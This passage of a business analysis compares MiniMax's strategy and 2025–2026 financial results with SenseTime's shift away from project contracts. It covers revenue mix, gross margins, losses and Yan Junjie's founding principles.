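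In the same speech, Yan described multi-agent systems built from specialised models, which are hard to reconcile with a bet on one model for every purpose. They are compatible with a weaker bet that a few broad models can each serve many uses and be adapted through further training. Yan did not say whether the specialised models would share a common base. If each needed its own data and training from scratch, the costs would resemble SenseTime's.

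In May 2026, Yan described how MiniMax works with industry experts to break tasks into checkable steps, according to 程 and 王. Checking matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Programming suits this well because a computer can run the code and test the result.

Suppose an accountant divides the monthly accounts into matching payments to invoices, listing the mismatches, adding up the totals and writing a summary for managers. A program can check the first three fairly easily. Checking the summary requires a human judge or another model, so teaching a model to write it costs more.

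MiniMax has to do some of this preparation separately for each field, as SenseTime did for each scenario. Minutes of a MiniMax call published by Dolphin Research even have a passage on "scenario selection", which puts programming first and then office work such as data analysis, financial reporting and slides. But each of these scenarios covers a type of work that people do in thousands of companies, whereas a SenseTime scenario could be smoke in one kind of factory.

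If MiniMax improves how M4 matches invoices, every M4 customer benefits because they share the same model. SenseTime often had to adjust a finished detector to the next site's cameras. Part of MiniMax's advantage may come from its choice of work, because spreadsheets and programming languages vary much less from place to place than lighting and camera angles do. Using a general model to monitor factory floors would still involve many of the difficulties SenseTime had.

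Some customisation has moved to the customer. MiniMax releases the parameters of many of its models, and companies and governments can run them on their own machines and train them further for their own needs, as 字母榜 noted. The result may still be a custom model, but the customer starts from a capable base and can do the work without MiniMax's engineers.

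## From project contracts to serving users directly

When a customer's own engineers adapt a model, the supplier can sell to many customers without hiring a team for each one. SenseTime's staff usually did the adapting themselves, and much of the company's income was project revenue, which comes from separately negotiated contracts, each with its own specification, delivery and acceptance. Customers often withhold a large part of the payment until acceptance, when they formally confirm that the system works as agreed.

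### Why project revenue grows slowly

In a hypothetical contract, a city agrees to pay 10 million yuan for a traffic system, with 20% due on signing, 60% on acceptance ten months later, and the last 20% a year after that. The supplier spends 8 million yuan on staff and equipment over the first ten months, so just before acceptance it has spent 6 million yuan more than it has received. The second payment covers that gap, and the supplier's entire profit of 2 million yuan arrives in the 22nd month. If the city takes six extra months to accept the system, and the supplier has to keep a team on site at 0.3 million yuan a month, it loses 1.8 million yuan of that profit.

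Winning more contracts makes the cash shortage worse. Ten such jobs at once would tie up 60 million yuan and need roughly ten teams. Finished work counts as revenue before the customer pays, with the unpaid amount recorded as receivables, so a company can report rising revenue while it struggles to pay salaries. The company can reuse models and tools, but staff have to repeat the installation and testing at each site. Income from a job stops when the job ends, unless the customer orders more.

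钛媒体's *AI公司终于赚钱了，商汤做对了什么？* (2026) lists similar faults: customers who do not stay, heavy resource use, difficulty growing and, at worst, a loss on every job. The article praises SenseTime for leaving this business, so it may overstate the old model's faults.

SenseTime's results fit the description but do not prove it. The first half of 2026 was the company's first profitable reporting period since it listed in December 2021, so it lost money in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Slow, labour-intensive contracts could explain those losses, but so could the cost of employing mostly scientists and engineers. SenseTime first published a figure for recurring revenue in August 2026, with a comparison for the first half of 2025, so its earlier accounts do not show directly how much of its income came from one-off work.

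### The three founding principles

Yan described three founding principles to 杨: serve users directly, go international and let technology lead. Most of the work he had managed at SenseTime, where city governments bought systems for their own streets, did not fit these principles.

His reasons concern AI rather than contracts. He justified serving users directly by saying that the model is the product, and going abroad by saying that AGI, if achieved, is bound to be infrastructure for all of humanity. He did not explain the third principle, but he said that at MiniMax, in practice, product managers who don't understand algorithms and can't code a demo will find it hard to make a good product.

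卜 adds two commercial reasons in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*: customers abroad are often more used to paying for subscriptions, and developer communities there are more mature. These may well have influenced Yan, but he did not mention them to 杨.

Yan has reportedly also explained why MiniMax avoided the project work that most Chinese AI start-ups chose in 2022, but no first-hand version of his explanation has surfaced. The reasons usually given, such as late payment and work that the supplier can't reuse, come from writers describing SenseTime or the industry in general.

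MiniMax built its first consumer product, Glow, to test its models. According to 钛媒体, Yan told the British podcast that the company had not expected so many users.

### The turn away from user growth

A company that serves users directly must still decide how to find them. In the 2010s, Chinese internet companies usually spent heavily on advertising, collected data from the users who arrived, and used that data to improve the product and attract more users.

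Yan reportedly rejected this method for AI in his LatePost interview of January 2025 and again on Luo Yonghao's podcast that December, arguing that more users do not by themselves make a better model. The original wording of both remarks is missing. The closest English version is in Turing Post, where Yan rejects the idea that "more users equals better products" and says that MiniMax is not optimising for monthly active users. At the Shanghai Forum, MiniMax vice president Xue similarly contrasted the internet's cycle of users and data with an AI cycle that depends on the model's intelligence.

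The difference lies in what the data is useful for. A video app can use the fact that someone skipped a clip directly to choose the next one. The record of a chat that someone enjoyed with a virtual companion shows what that person liked, but it doesn't help a model find a fault in a computer program, and ten million more chats of the same kind would add very little.

Yan had to revise one lesson that seemed to follow from the project business. Selling directly to users instead of city departments removed the custom contracts, but a large audience did not improve the models the way it had improved video apps. He did not give up on consumer data entirely, since he had also argued that enterprise tasks are too narrow and predictable. In January 2026 he still cited MiniMax's 212 million users, but as proof that demand for AI was real.

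MiniMax's sales and marketing costs fell by about 40% in 2025 while its revenue rose by 159%, Wallstreetcn (2026) reported from the results call. Revenue from the consumer business more than doubled despite lower advertising. On the call, Yan proposed that the value of an AI platform is the density of intelligence multiplied by the throughput of tokens, a formula that does not include the number of users.

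### MiniMax's results

Consumer products brought in most of MiniMax's revenue until the end of 2025. Wallstreetcn's *When the model begins to grow into a platform* (2026) and 業績會第一現場's *MINIMAX Full-Year 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast* give the revenue split for that year, and 卜 gives the half-year figures. A few figures in the table are calculated from theirs. Amounts are in millions of US dollars.

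| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 30.5 | 79.0 | 30.4 | 116.6 |
| Consumer products | 21.8 | 53.1 | 21.2 | 42.6 |
| API platform and business services | 8.7 | 26.0 | 9.2 | 73.9 |
| Gross margin | 12.2% | 25.4% | 12.1% | 17.9% |
| Revenue from outside mainland China | – | 73% | 72% | 61% |

The 2025 results support the second founding principle well. 程 and 王 put the share of revenue from abroad at 73%, far more than a business built on Chinese city contracts could expect. The share has since fallen because sales in mainland China grew faster than sales elsewhere. Mainland sales rose from $8.6 million to $45.7 million in a year, while sales elsewhere more than tripled.

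However, 财新网's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) reported that the API platform and business services had replaced consumer products as MiniMax's main source of revenue. As recently as February 2026, Sun (2026), in *当AI必须展示其盈亏*, used the two companies' share-listing documents to contrast MiniMax's application-driven route with its rival Zhipu's infrastructure-first one. Within six months, MiniMax was earning 63% of its revenue from the platform side.

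Consumer products now bring in little more than a third of MiniMax's revenue, but its API customers can still count as users it serves directly. A developer opens an account, sends requests and pays for them, usually without a negotiated specification or an acceptance test. Some larger customers do have to negotiate. Under the licence for the H3 video model, a company whose product uses H3 and earns more than $20 million a year needs written permission from MiniMax. Such an agreement covers the right to use the model, so it need not involve custom engineering.

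API revenue has its own cost problem, because each request uses computing power and costs rise with sales. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax spent $95.8 million to provide services that brought in $116.6 million. That left a gross margin of about 18%, before the costs of research, marketing and administration.

Sources appear to disagree on whether that margin is improving, probably because they use different starting points. 卜 reports a rise from 12.1% to 17.9%, while 黄青春 (2026), in the Huxiu article *在座各位，谁还站MiniMax？*, reports a fall from 33.5% to 17.8%. The company's 2025 results imply a margin of about 34% for the second half of that year, close to 黄's starting figure. The margin was therefore higher than a year earlier but only about half that of the previous six months.

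Compared with the second half of 2025, MiniMax took in about $68 million more revenue but only about $4 million more gross profit. 黄 blames the drop in margin on a price war among Chinese model companies and on the Token Plan, a cheap subscription that brought in many business customers. MiniMax attributed the improvement over the year to more efficient infrastructure. Both explanations can be right, since a company can cut the cost of each request and still cut its prices faster.

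The reported loss for the first half of 2026 fell 11% from a year earlier to $358 million, but the adjusted loss more than doubled to $293 million. The adjusted figure gives a better idea of what the business costs to run because it leaves out share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the value of certain financial liabilities, which can produce a large loss on paper without using any cash. Research and development alone cost $297 million, about two and a half times revenue.

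Growth seems to have accelerated after June. MiniMax said its annualised revenue passed $800 million in August, with over 80% coming from businesses. 黄 points out that the company multiplied one week's revenue by 52, whereas the usual method is to multiply a monthly average by 12. A product launch or promotion that week would inflate the result. The figure implies revenue of about $15 million that week, compared with an average of just under $6 million a week in the second quarter, so growth would still be substantial after a generous allowance for a good week. Investors remained cautious, and the company's market value after the half-year results was about a quarter of its March peak.

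### SenseTime's first profit

SenseTime made a net profit of 620 million yuan on revenue of 2.91 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to 钛媒体. Its gross margin was 41.4%, more than twice MiniMax's. DoNews' *不止于追赶 SOTA，商汤想寻找 AI 的下一种可能* reported a gross margin of 43.4% on revenue of 3.79 billion yuan for the first three quarters, which implies a margin of about 50% in the third quarter.

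Yan's SenseTime years are hard to treat only as a warning, because SenseTime is profitable and keeps a larger share of its revenue than his own company, which is losing money on a large scale.

SenseTime has changed its business too. Generative AI accounted for 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so the profit is weak evidence about the computer-vision contracts of 2021. Investment gains and spending cuts also raised the profit. 钛媒体 reports considerable gains, without giving their size, and a 15% cut in spending on research, sales and administration.

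SenseTime still did one-off work after moving to generative AI. In the first half of 2025, generative AI made up about 77% of its revenue, but only 21.6% of revenue was recurring. A year later the recurring share had reached 39.3%. SenseTime's chief executive, Xu Li, defines recurring revenue as income from contracts in force during the period that customers can be expected to keep renewing. The other 60.7% is an upper limit on the share from projects, since it may also include single sales of equipment or software.

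| SenseTime revenue, billions of yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| Other | 1.85 | 1.77 |
| Total | 2.36 | 2.91 |

All of SenseTime's growth over the year therefore came from recurring revenue, while the rest shrank slightly. That is progress away from one-off contracts, but they still account for most of its sales. Revenue also remains uneven. SenseTime took in about 0.88 billion yuan in the third quarter, compared with an average of 1.46 billion per quarter in the first half.

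Some of SenseTime's new work may resemble its old project work. According to DoNews, the company combines a common system for managing AI agents with forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's business to fit the software to it. In November it released a version of its office assistant for financial companies, for work including credit risk, insurance claims and compliance. A bank that needs engineers on site takes a lot of labour to serve, even if it pays by subscription. SenseTime's advantage over its position in 2021 would be that it could reuse the same models and management system for other banks.

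SenseTime also sells computing services, including to four outside companies that build foundation models. Its cloud platform processed 6 trillion tokens a day in October, up from 2.4 trillion in July. SenseTime's margin therefore combines software, services and infrastructure, and can be compared only roughly with that of MiniMax's API business.

A better margin would not be enough to make MiniMax profitable at its present size. With SenseTime's gross margin of 41.4%, MiniMax's gross profit for the first half of 2026 would have been about $48 million instead of $21 million. That would still have covered only a sixth of its research spending. Yan's plan depends on rapid growth as well as cheaper computation. When asked on the British podcast how MiniMax would become profitable, he said that technical innovation to lower the cost of running models would protect both revenue growth and future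 profits.

### An infrastructure company

Yan extended that argument at MiniMax's partner event on 6 December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日* (2026), the company had rebuilt almost 80% of its infrastructure in a year, including its computing clusters, storage and the isolated environments where it trains models on tasks. Yan described MiniMax as an "AI-native infrastructure company" that serves its own needs.

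Yan said that only one department had worked on language models during the development of MiniMax's disappointing M3 model, and that the whole company had since reorganised around the single goal of advancing the frontier of intelligence. He also wanted specialists from other professions to help improve the models instead of only supplying data or assessments. For M4, MiniMax trained 28 expert models for different fields in parallel and then combined their abilities in one model.

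According to 东方财富网, Yan said MiniMax had also redesigned how it works with customers, but neither account of the event describes the new arrangements. If a customer's specialists help train a model that MiniMax then sells to everyone, the company can spread the cost of their work over many sales. Giving each large customer its own team and its own version would bring back some of the costs of project work. Yan invited partners to help expand the infrastructure, but the reports do not indicate whether MiniMax intends to sell its capacity to outsiders, as SenseTime already does.
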